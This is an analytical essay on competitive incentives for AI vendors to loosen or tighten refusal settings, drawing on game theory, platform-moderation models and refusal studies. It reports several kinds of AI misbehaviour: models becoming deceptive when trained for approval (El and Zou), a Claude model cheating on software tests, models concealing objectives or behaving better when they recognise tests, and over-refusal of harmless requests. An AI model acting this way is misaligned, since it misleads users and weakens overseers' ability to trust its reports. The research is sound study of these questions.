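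If B is strict, A gains 3 by loosening its setting, because customers B refuses switch to A. If B is permissive, A still gains 2 by loosening, because it stops losing customers to B. A therefore does better by loosening in either case, and the same is true of B. Both end up permissive and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each by staying strict. They earn less because neither wins customers from the other, both deal with more abuse and complaints, and some cautious buyers leave the market. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

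If loosening a model required retraining that cost 4 units, neither vendor would gain by going first, because the benefit is only 3. Cheap customization removes that obstacle, so the first vendor to loosen its model keeps almost the whole benefit.

The table covers only the vendors. Suppose each permissive vendor also does 5 units of harm to outsiders, such as the tenants who receive a landlord's frightening letters. When both vendors loosen, they lose 4 units between them and outsiders lose 10, but the outsiders' loss doesn't affect either vendor's decision. It would if permissive vendors had to pay for some of the harm. A charge above 3 would keep both vendors strict, and a charge below 2 would change nothing. With a charge between 2 and 3, one vendor would loosen and the other would stay strict, because loosening would benefit a vendor only if its rival stayed strict.

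The vendors' own loss is also less certain than the harm to outsiders. If permissive settings attracted new customers, both vendors might earn 11 instead of 8, and only outsiders would then have a reason to want the outcome changed.

Because real vendors compete year after year, the threat of retaliation could keep them strict. Suppose each vendor stays strict as long as the other does, but loosens for good if the other loosens. A vendor that loosens first earns 13 once and 8 a year from then on, instead of 10 every year. With these numbers, staying strict is worthwhile if the vendor values next year's profit at 60 percent or more of this year's. Cheap customization strengthens the threat because a rival can retaliate within days. But the threat only works if vendors can see each other's settings, and they can't see a system prompt written for one business customer. It also does little to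 deter a newcomer with a modified open-weight model, because the newcomer has no share of the strict market to lose.

### What a refusal costs the vendor

The incentive to loosen a model's settings depends on how many customers refusals drive away. Kireyev (2026) estimated part of this loss in *RAW* using logs of real conversations. Because a model's replies are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes accepts a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

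The logs covered 15 models, some with two groups of users. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. These estimates adjust for the fact that people who make risky requests tend to leave early however the model replies. For Koala-13B, the adjustment reduced the gap between refused and accepted requests from 21 points to 3.

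The penalty for refusing also depends on who is asking. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal among general users but only 2.9 in a sample with many risky requests. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. These users seem to have treated refusals as obstacles to get around.

These figures are only loosely related to the 13 and the 6 in the game. Someone who abandons a conversation may come back tomorrow, and Kireyev didn't measure cancelled accounts. Enthusiasts and testers were also overrepresented among the users, so Kireyev warns against applying the magnitudes to consumer products. Kireyev cites a study by Stefan Pasch that found a steeper penalty on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36 to 8 percent. Voting takes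 little effort, but the voters could see a rival's answer, which is the situation a strict vendor has to worry about.

A strict vendor can reduce the loss by refusing more tactfully. In a user study by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Let Them Down Easy!*, flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial compliance the mildest. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91. Average satisfaction across all answers was 3.21, compared with 3.38 for people who met no refusals. That difference is small, but these refusals concerned what the AI was able to answer, and people may resent a moral refusal more.

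Users may also want only so much compliance. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 people who consulted a chatbot about economic and social decisions. Those given a version instructed to be more sycophantic found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's initial leaning, but there was no trend toward more sycophancy after 2024. Companies could easily make more flattering models but apparently choose not to.

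This is good evidence that competition doesn't push every pleasing trait to its extreme, but it is weaker evidence about permissive settings. Flattery can put off a user who wants advice because it makes the advice less informative, whereas a user who wants a threatening letter loses nothing when the model agrees to write it.

### What happened on platforms that live on advertising

Social media companies faced a similar choice before chatbots were common. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) models a platform that is free for users and funded by advertisers. It carries both safe content and unsafe content, which is objectionable but not clearly illegal. The platform sets an advertising price, *p*, and a moderation intensity, *m*, which in the simplest version is the share of unsafe content it removes.

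A user who joins gets

*u* + *φ*(1 − *m*) − *γa*

where *u* is the value of the safe content, *φ* is the value of the unsafe content (negative if users dislike it), *a* is the number of ads and *γ* is the annoyance each ad causes. An advertiser who joins gets

*rn* − *λ*(1 − *m*) − *p*

where *n* is the number of users, *r* is the revenue from each of them, and *λ* is the damage to the brand from appearing alongside unsafe content.

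Stricter moderation affects advertisers in two ways. It always attracts them by reducing the risk to their brands (the brand-safety effect), but it also changes the size of the audience they can reach (the audience effect). If users dislike unsafe content, removing it enlarges the audience, so advertisers benefit from both effects. If users enjoy it, removing it drives some of them away. When *λ* is no greater than *rφ*, the lost audience matters at least as much as the brand damage, and the platform removes nothing.

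There are examples of both effects. Madio and Quinn mention that Tumblr lost nearly 30 percent of its traffic after it banned pornography in late 2018, partly to protect advertisers. When Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022 and planned to relax its rules, the media buyer GroupM classified the site as high-risk, and several luxury brands stopped or paused their advertising.

Between the extremes, the platform removes some of the unsafe content. With values from Madio and Quinn's illustrations (*u* = *r* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.5, with cheap moderation) and a brand risk of *λ* = 0.3, their formula has the platform removing 27 percent of it if users mildly enjoy unsafe content (*φ* = 0.05), 31 percent if they don't care, and 35 percent if they mildly dislike it (*φ* = −0.05). If moderation costs two and a half times as much, the 27 percent drops to 10 percent. So cheap customization can also favour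 strict settings, because a cheap policy-reading classifier would lead this platform to remove more.

Madio and Quinn judge whether the platform moderates too little or too much by the combined gains of the platform, its advertisers and its users. The platform removes too much when unsafe content hardly bothers users but could badly hurt advertisers, because the platform then caters to the advertisers. It tends to remove too little when users strongly dislike unsafe content. Removing more would attract more advertisers, and the extra ads would annoy users.

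If users enjoy unsafe content, whether a platform removes too much or too little of it depends on whether their enjoyment counts as a benefit. If it doesn't, the platform removes too little as long as the damage to brands is modest, but if it does, the platform is more likely to be removing too much. Neither calculation includes people who don't use the platform, so a platform that is too strict by this measure could still be too lax for a non-user targeted by a harassment campaign on it.

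Madio and Quinn then add a second platform. Each user joins only one of the two, while advertisers can use both. Competition becomes fiercer as users find it easier to switch. The result is that fiercer competition loosens moderation whenever

*φ* > −*γλ*/2

In the example above, the right-hand side is −0.075, so competition would loosen moderation for all three groups of users, including the one that mildly dislikes unsafe content. This is because a cleaner site attracts more advertisers, and competition makes it easier for users who are tired of ads to leave. Competition makes the platforms stricter only if users dislike unsafe content strongly enough to outweigh the extra ads. Madio and Quinn conclude that competition between similar platforms may start a race to the bottom in moderation.

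### When a popular platform can stay strict

A large platform may be able to resist competitive pressure to loosen its rules because its users don't want to leave their friends. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) shows how strict such a platform can be before it loses users to a rival without rules.

In the model, an influencer on the popular platform wants followers to believe a claim whether or not it is true. The influencer always reports the claim when it is true and sometimes when it is false. Followers know how often the influencer lies, and stop believing the reports if the lies are too frequent. The popular platform limits how often the influencer may lie. If the limit is too tight, the influencer moves to the rival platform, and followers must choose between the influencer's news and the friends who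 stay behind.

In one of Sasaki and Langbort's examples, users form a chain, and each passes the news to the next with a probability of 90 percent. Without a limit, the influencer would lie in 58 percent of the cases where the claim is false, which is the most followers will tolerate. By their formulas, the popular platform can lower this to about 27 percent. If the platform set a tighter limit, the influencer would do better by telling more lies to a smaller audience on the rival platform.

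Several conditions allow the popular platform to be stricter:

- It offers better ways to interact with friends than its rival does.
- Its users belong to tight communities, whose members are reluctant to leave one by one.
- News spreads widely, so an influencer who leaves gives up a large, distant audience. In an idealized network that branches without end, the platform can ban lying altogether if each person who hears the news passes it on to more than one other person on average and the rival's social features aren't far better.

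Strictness is harder to maintain when news doesn't spread far and the influencer's closest followers are sympathizers, because those followers make up most of the audience and will move with the influencer.

Sasaki and Langbort assume a single rival and users who choose one platform. They argue that more rivals would help the popular platform, because users who left would scatter among them and none would become attractive. If people could use both platforms freely, they could follow the influencer without leaving, and the popular platform could be as strict as it liked. This advantage disappears if people have limited time and spend it all on the platform they like best. Sasaki and Langbort also leave out advertisers, who would only make strictness easier.

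Users' attachment to a platform can protect a permissive one just as it can protect a strict one. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) gives the example of Economics Job Market Rumors, an often toxic forum for academic economists. The American Economic Association set up more professional alternatives, but they failed to displace it. By this account, a market can stay permissive even if many users would prefer a cleaner platform, because each of them wants to be where the others are.

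### Training a model to win approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether a model can become less honest when nobody decides to loosen its rules and its owner only trains it to please an audience. They simulated three markets, in which a model wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

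The audience consisted of 20 characters with different biographies, all played by another model, GPT-4o mini. Training went as follows:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Each character commented on both messages and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it.
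4. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the characters' comments.

El and Zou trained adapters for two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on 1,024 items per market. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items and used GPT-4o to check the messages for falsehoods and other problems. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent against the untrained version means that training made the model no more popular.

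| Market | Model | Contests won | Share of messages with each problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
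| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nearly all the problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from the article's "at least 78" to 80.

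The increases look more dramatic in the summary El and Zou presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It reports 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, which is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in the table. It also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. Winning approval doesn't always require more falsehood. In the table's one clear exception, which is also large, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

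The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, on average misrepresentation and populism again rose by almost a fifth, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Populism is the most debatable of the measures, since a populist statement can be true and can reflect what voters think.

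A simulated audience can show which way training on approval pushes a model when nothing counteracts it, but it is weaker evidence about people. El and Zou did ask human participants to compare sales pitches by Llama before and after training, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. That closely matches the simulation and suggests that the gain in persuasiveness is real. But the participants never received the products. A customer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller, while the simulated characters could not do any of this. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish fabrication, which could reduce the effect.

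The experiment also lacks a control model trained on randomly chosen messages. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the increase in falsehood might come from the extra training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

Still, a deployer could easily do the kind of training used in the experiment. A shop that trains a cheap adapter on the pitches that sell best might unintentionally make its sales model slightly less honest. Some developers already guard against part of this risk. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the job because it involved elections. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

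### What carries over to AI vendors

The assumption that customers can easily switch to a rival fits AI models well. A consumer can open another chatbot in a new tab, and a company that buys access through an API can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Saved conversations, staff habits and long contracts slow switching, but for most people, having friends on a chatbot isn't the reason they use it. A strict AI vendor therefore can't count on the protection that Sasaki and Langbort describe.

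A strict chatbot vendor may have a different protection, because customers can easily use two chatbots. A novelist can keep a strict assistant for most work and use a permissive one for battle scenes, so the strict vendor loses a few requests but keeps the customer. If a strict vendor facing a permissive rival earned 9 in the opening game instead of 6, it would do better to stay strict than to loosen and earn 8, and the market would settle with one strict vendor and one permissive one. The prediction that every vendor loosens its settings therefore depends heavily on whether refused customers leave completely or only go elsewhere for the refused task.

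Madio and Quinn's result is harder to apply to AI vendors, because subscriptions and usage fees replace much of the advertising. This removes the advertisers who punish a platform for unsafe content, but also the annoying ads that helped to drive the race to the bottom in their model. If ads didn't bother users at all (*γ* = 0), competition would loosen moderation only when users enjoyed unsafe content. For a vendor without ads, the effect of competition therefore depends mostly on what its paying customers want, and many of them may care about its reputation.

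The other big difference from social media is that an AI vendor's model writes the content itself and shows it only to the person who asked. On social media, an offensive post can appear in anyone's feed, so users who dislike such posts have a reason to leave. An AI vendor can sell a permissive setting to people who want it without exposing other customers to the results, which removes one of the main restraints in Madio and Quinn's model. But the vendor can't blame an anonymous user for what its own model wrote, and its name is attached to any shocking answer that becomes public. xAI's chatbot Grok is an obvious case for testing whether this drives customers away.

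Under some conditions, competition could make AI products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI help desks. When a help desk gives bad legal advice or insults a customer, the agency bears the cost. An agency that invests in a safer model has lower costs per sale, so it can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits. The developer, however, may invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and receives only part of the benefit.

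This result is compatible with the opening game because the two models are about different things. In Tsoy's model, safety means fewer mistakes, and a safer AI is never less useful to the firm's customers. A permissive setting isn't a mistake, since the customer gets what they asked for. Tsoy's firms also pay for their accidents, whereas the landlord's AI vendor pays nothing when the tenants are frightened. Competition can therefore reduce the errors that cost a vendor money while weakening its refusals of requests that harm only other people.

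## The case that markets reward restraint

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that competition has so far made AI models behave better. He says the pressure to release stronger models also gives companies a powerful incentive to build tools that find and correct bad behaviour.

Rinehart's evidence comes from automated audits. An auditor model puts the model under test in a realistic situation and tries, over several turns, to get it to deceive, flatter, commit sabotage or help with misuse. A separate judge model then scores the conversation. Misalignment on this measure fell sharply during 2025. Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives the details in *Alignment is not solved*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the two models Anthropic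 had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Google's and OpenAI's models also got better, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5.

Elon Musk's company xAI is an exception. It competes with the other three, but Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". If competition alone produced aligned models, xAI's should have improved too. Leike's account suggests another cause, that the fixes turned out to be easy. When Anthropic added some purpose-made training material, one class of bad behaviour in models that act on their own fell almost to zero. A company might make an easy fix because customers demand it, because its staff care or because it fears a bad headline, and audit scores don't show which. Leike also notes that an equally capable malicious version of Claude would be easy to make.

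The scores are a rough measure because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic thinks this explains little of its own models' improvement, but Leike can't say the same for other companies' models. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic has since warned investors that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. Rinehart also accepts that the trend may not last as models become more capable.

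### Doing what the customer asks and protecting others

A model is aligned with its customer if it does what the customer asks, honestly and competently. It shows restraint if it refuses the customer in order to protect someone else. Customers will pay for honest work. A programmer whose model cheats on software tests, as Leike says Claude Sonnet 3.7 often did, has good reason to switch vendors. Restraint is harder to sell. A model that never deceives its user could still write effective threatening letters for a landlord.

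The audits measure both qualities, since they also test whether a model will help with misuse. A better total score could therefore come mostly from the part that customers pay for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and the trust and reliability that businesses want to buy. Both benefit the buyer, so they are weak evidence of how a vendor treats outsiders whose interests conflict with the buyer's.

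Competition seems to have weakened restraint where it slows a company down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the one line in its safety policy that could have stopped a release, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

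Kaplan's argument is fairly reasonable, since one company's pause may achieve little if the others carry on. It concerns how fast to release models rather than which requests they should refuse, but the reasoning is the same as in the two-vendor game, where a vendor that stays strict alone loses customers to its rival.

### Removing content to please the other customers

A company may also restrain some customers because others will pay for the restraint. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, show how this can work on a social media platform that removes offensive posts to please its users. The platform in Madio and Quinn's model removes them to please advertisers.

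Each user has a position *x* between 0 and 1, which measures how extreme the user's own posts are. Users are spread evenly along the scale. They agree on which posts are more extreme but differ in what they can stand, because each minds only posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a cut-off *y* and deletes everything above it, and the people whose posts it deletes leave. If everyone between *x* and *y* joins, a user at *x* gets

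*αx* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2

The first term is the pleasure of posting, which is greater for extreme users, and *v* is the pleasure of reading. The last term adds up the extremeness of all the posts between the user's position and the cut-off.

An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform also chooses a fee, and it wants the largest possible total of fees. With *v* = 0.25, the formulas give these results:

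| | Advertising | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Posting matters little (*α* = 0.2) | Deletes posts above 0.71; the mildest 71% of people join | Deletes posts above 0.41; the mildest 41% join and pay 0.17 |
| Posting matters more (*α* = 0.5) | Deletes posts above 0.71; the mildest 71% join | Deletes nothing; the most extreme 29% join and pay 0.35 |

At a cut-off of 0.71, the mildest users are only just willing to join for free. The advertising platform stops there, because deleting more would drive some users away without attracting anyone new. The subscription platform needs people to pay, so it keeps deleting until the mildest users find the site worth a fee. When posting matters more, the subscription platform does better by deleting nothing, doubling the fee and selling only to the enthusiasts.

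The advertising platform therefore moderates more often, but the subscription platform is harsher when it does moderate. In this example, the advertising platform deletes posts whenever *α* is below 0.71, and the subscription platform only when *α* is below about 0.32. Liu and colleagues expect subscription platforms to cluster at the permissive and strict extremes. An earlier version of their paper, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), gives Gab as a permissive example and LinkedIn as a strict one.

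They also compared the written rules of 103 platforms. Only two had no moderation, and both relied on subscriptions. Among the rest, platforms funded by advertising tended to have laxer rules. This fits the theory, but two platforms is a very small sample, and the hired readers graded the written policies, which may not match what the platforms deleted.

The theory also depends on why extreme posts bother people. If users minded only how far a post was from their own position, and not how extreme it was in itself, deleting posts would attract too few new users to be worthwhile, and no platform in the model would moderate.

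### Why a better filter can loosen the rules

Liu and colleagues then drop the assumption that the platform deletes exactly the posts it means to. Its filter now deletes a post above the cut-off with probability ½ + *k* and a post below it with probability ½ − *k*. If *k* is 0.4, for example, the filter catches 90 percent of the posts it should delete but also removes 10 percent of the harmless ones.

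A platform with a very poor filter doesn't moderate, because it would delete too many harmless posts. As accuracy improves, moderation becomes worthwhile. But once the filter is good enough, further improvement leads the platform to raise its cut-off, and the average post becomes more extreme. This is because the platform can keep mild users happy while deleting less, which also lets it keep some of the more extreme users.

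An advertising platform may turn down a perfect filter, even a free one, when people don't much mind having their posts deleted. An imperfect filter then keeps many extreme users on the site, which makes the audience larger. A subscription platform always prefers the better filter because it can charge for the improvement. In an essay on the research, Yildirim, Zhang and Liu conclude that executives who blame lax moderation on imperfect technology may have little reason to perfect it.

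An AI vendor can loosen its settings without lowering its standards. A crude filter that can't distinguish a novelist's battle scene from a threat has to block both. If the vendor replaces it with a more precise filter, it can allow the scene and still block the threat. The vendor would then look more permissive by a count of refusals, although nobody outside the transaction would be worse off.

### Private conversations and business buyers

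The main force in this model is weak in a consumer chatbot, because subscribers don't read each other's conversations. But a business that offers a chatbot to its own customers, such as a bank with a help desk, has to answer for the worst thing it tells any of them. Such a business resembles the mild users in the model, who pay more for a site with nothing shocking on it. A vendor that sells mainly to these businesses has a commercial reason to be strict, while one that sells to enthusiasts has a reason to allow nearly everything. This matches the model's prediction that subscription businesses will tend to be either very strict or very permissive.

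However, the bank needs only its own help desk to be strict. Its business gives the vendor a reason to show restraint in general only if the bank cares what the vendor does elsewhere, perhaps because it doesn't want to be linked to a notorious company.

### Charging the permissive vendor

The two-vendor game can show how large such a reaction has to be. Without the reaction, a vendor gains 3 units by loosening against a strict rival and 2 against a permissive one. Suppose that a permissive vendor loses 4 units through lost business customers, lost investment or lawsuits.

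| | B is strict | B is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 9 |
| **A is permissive** | A earns 9, B earns 6 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A vendor now earns more by staying strict whatever its rival does (10 rather than 9 if the rival is strict, 6 rather than 4 if the rival is permissive), so both stay strict and earn 10 each. A loss of 1 would not be enough to keep them strict, because a permissive vendor would then earn 12 against a strict rival and 7 against a permissive one, still more than the 10 and 6 it would earn by being strict.

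Suppliers can impose such a loss too. In 2022 Google began requiring apps in its Play Store to remove violent threats and misinformation more strictly. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) studied three social media platforms popular with people who dislike moderation and found that this kind of pressure can change what people say there. AI vendors also depend on app stores, payment companies and cloud companies. OpenAI shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT, which suggests that a large vendor can decide the drawbacks of a looser setting outweigh its benefits.

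A fixed loss of 4 is probably too simple, though, because offended buyers need somewhere else to go. Suppose a permissive vendor loses 4 when its rival is strict, but only 1 when its rival is permissive, since buyers then have no stricter alternative. Against a strict rival, a vendor gets 9 by loosening and 10 by staying strict, so it stays strict. Against a permissive rival, it gets 7 by loosening and 6 by staying strict, so it loosens. The market can therefore settle with both vendors strict or both permissive, and a reputation for caution protects the norm only while most vendors still have one. Lawsuits would be a steadier deterrent, because an injured person can sue regardless of what other vendors do.

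The loss will also differ between vendors. A newcomer with no banks among its customers has little business to lose by being permissive. If it would lose only 1 and an established rival would lose 4, the newcomer becomes permissive and earns 12, while the rival stays strict and earns 6.

A vendor can also lose customers by being strict, and the game's outcome depends on the difference between this loss and the loss from being permissive. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit all lawful uses of it. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. If a vendor lost 2 units this way, a penalty of 4 for permissiveness would be a net penalty of only 2.

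### When firms are too strict

A vendor that fears bad publicity may refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues find that profit can lead to too much moderation even without this fear. They compare each platform with a planner who maximizes users' total benefit. In the example with *v* = 0.25, the planner would delete posts above 0.61 when posting matters little, so the subscription platform, which deletes posts above 0.41, is too strict and the advertising platform is too lax. When posting matters more, the planner would delete nothing, so the advertising platform is too strict. It deletes posts to gain mild users and ignores how much the people it drives out enjoyed the site.

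*Excessive Content Moderation* (Rendo, 2025) adds competition between a mainstream platform funded by advertising and a fringe platform with no rules. When the mainstream platform tightens its rules, some users move to the fringe platform and take extreme content with them. If users strongly prefer to be where others are, the mainstream platform's most profitable policy is stricter than is best for society. A law requiring even more moderation could then make online content less safe overall.

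Ng and Taylor (2025), in *Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, some moderation helps truthful people show that they are truthful, but it also leads them to put less effort into what they write. The best policy may therefore be limited moderation.

Rendo's leakage has a clear parallel in AI. A security tester whose chatbot refuses to analyse malicious code can download an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and the strict vendor then loses the customer and any chance to notice misuse. The result about excessive strictness is harder to apply to AI because it depends on strong network effects, which chatbots mostly lack. Liu and colleagues' planner and Madio and Quinn's measure also leave out people who don't use the platform, so a policy that looks too strict might be about right.

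### Selling looser settings to vetted customers

When customization is cheap, a vendor no longer has to choose one group of customers. In the second row of the social media example, the advertising platform serves the mildest 71 percent of people and the subscription platform serves the other 29 percent. An AI vendor with two settings could serve both groups. If offering a permissive setting to everyone would damage its reputation, the vendor can keep a strict default and offer the permissive setting only to customers it has checked.

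Anthropic does this for computer security, where the same skills serve attackers and defenders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most security work. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of looser access, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic relaxes its filters for these customers, so it doesn't have to train a separate model for them. In return, they accept closer monitoring, according to *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade site LeMagIT.

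A vetted tier makes it easier for the market to keep the default strict. If the tier brings a strict vendor 2.5 units after the cost of checking applicants, and doesn't hurt its reputation, the vendor earns 12.5 against a strict rival and 8.5 against a permissive one. If it instead loosened the default for everybody and lost 1 unit of goodwill, it would earn 12 against a strict rival and 7 against a permissive one. A goodwill loss of 1 is therefore enough to keep vendors strict, though it was too small without the tier.

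Vendors don't always decide who gets access to their models. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore its Mythos 5 model to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations, two weeks after effectively banning it. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of approval to become the long-term default.

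Vetting also works better in some fields than in others. A security firm can show contracts and a nurse can show a licence, but a novelist has no credentials to prove the battle scene is for a book. The landlord could easily prove that he owns the building, but an identity check only establishes who a customer is. The vendor has to monitor customers to learn what they then do to other people.

A vendor that charges for looser restrictions also has a reason to keep its default stricter than safety requires, because every harmless request the default refuses makes the paid tier more attractive.

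## Whether norms split between vendors or within them

A vendor that keeps a strict default and sells looser access to vetted customers already applies two norms to the same request. Norms could also split between vendors, with each firm offering one setting that differs from its rivals'. If a vendor offered fifty settings but almost everyone stayed on the default, the norm would hardly have split at all.

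One way to tell these outcomes apart is to calculate the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same setting. If two vendors with different defaults each serve half the market, the chance is 50 percent. If one vendor serves everyone and its users spread evenly over four settings, it is 25 percent. If a vendor offers fifty settings and 95 percent of users keep the default, it is about 90 percent.

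Whether norms split between vendors or within them matters to anyone who wants to change a norm, because a vendor can withdraw one of its own settings overnight but can't withdraw a rival's default.

### What a new setting has to earn

Suppose a value setting earns $10 per user a year, and the vendor wants to recover its costs within a year. If tuning the model costs $800,000 and testing and legal review cost another $200,000, the vendor needs 100,000 users for that setting. If tuning becomes almost free, the vendor still needs about 20,000.

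To see how this affects variety, suppose the largest group that wants its own setting has a million members, the second largest has half a million, the third largest has a third of a million, and so on.

| Tuning | Testing and legal review | Users needed | Settings that pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $200,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Almost nothing | $200,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Almost nothing | $50,000 | 5,000 | 200 |

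Cheaper tuning increases the number of settings on the market from 10 to 50. After that, further cuts in tuning costs add no more settings, and only cheaper checking makes it viable to serve smaller groups. A modifier who skips the checks can serve a group with very few users, so the settings for the smallest groups will tend to come from the people who test least.

The number of users a setting needs to cover its costs depends as much on the $10 of revenue per user as on the costs themselves. Sacra estimates in *Monetization Split in Alt‑Right Platforms* that Gab and Truth Social, two social networks that advertise looser rules than their rivals, earn only about $4 per user, compared with $10 at Twitter and $45 at Facebook. At $4 per user, a setting that costs $200,000 to check needs 50,000 users to cover that cost, instead of 20,000.

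A newcomer also has to expect established vendors to copy it. Suppose 60,000 customers of an established vendor would prefer a setting it doesn't offer, and a newcomer builds that setting for $200,000. If the established vendor does nothing, all 60,000 leave and the newcomer takes in $600,000 a year. If the established vendor builds the same setting, also for $200,000, perhaps three quarters of them stay because their saved work and contracts are there. The established vendor then keeps $450,000 a year it would have lost, which is more than it spent on the setting. The newcomer gets 15,000 users and $150,000 a year, which doesn't cover its costs.

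Under these assumptions, a newcomer that expects to be copied needs a group of 80,000, not far below the old minimum of 100,000. The smallest viable groups are safer. Below about 27,000 members, copying would save the established vendor less than $200,000 in revenue, so it won't copy. For groups between 27,000 and 80,000, the newcomer stays away because it expects to be copied. The established vendor then has no need to build the setting either, unless it would attract new customers or people would pay extra for it. Cheap copying can therefore leave a group of 60,000 with neither a new vendor nor a setting from the established one.

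Established vendors are less able to copy a setting when offering it would embarrass them or when customers wouldn't trust their version. A religious school might doubt a religious setting from a company that also sells an erotic one, and OpenAI shelved its adult mode. This suggests that large vendors will offer most of the respectable settings, and that newcomers will have their best chances with settings large vendors don't want to be associated with.

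Khaw (2026) expects platforms themselves to take sides. *Moderation as Strategy*, a student thesis in a series from Warwick and Monash universities, models competing platforms that decide which content providers to host, weighing advertising revenue against the cost of moderation. Users prefer a platform that is close to their own views and offers plenty of variety. In equilibrium, competition over variety cancels out, leaving ideological tilt as the main difference between platforms. Polarization, the most robust result, maximizes the platforms' profits but makes moderates worse off. General-interest platforms would be best for society but are hard to sustain.

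The argument applies only partly to AI. A platform with one political tilt has to choose a side, but an AI vendor can sell a conservative tutor to one school and a progressive tutor to another. Khaw's result therefore applies better to a vendor's defaults than to its full range of products, and even for defaults it depends on customers caring about a tilt they can change.

### When a newcomer can win users by its rules

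On a social network, people choose a set of rules and a crowd at the same time. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, model what happens when the crowd reacts to the rules. Each user posts at one point on a line, which might represent political views from left to right, and likes posts from some stretch of the line that includes that point. The platform chooses a window and bans everyone who posts outside it. A user joins, or stays, if she likes a large enough share of what the others post. That share is her threshold:

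*θ* = *λb*/(1 + *λb*)

Here *b* is the cost to her of a post she dislikes, relative to the pleasure of one she likes, and *λ* is the fraction of disliked posts that get through the platform's filter, if any. If *b* is 1, she needs to like half of the posts on an unfiltered platform (*λ* = 1), but only a fifth of them if the filter lets through a quarter of the posts she dislikes.

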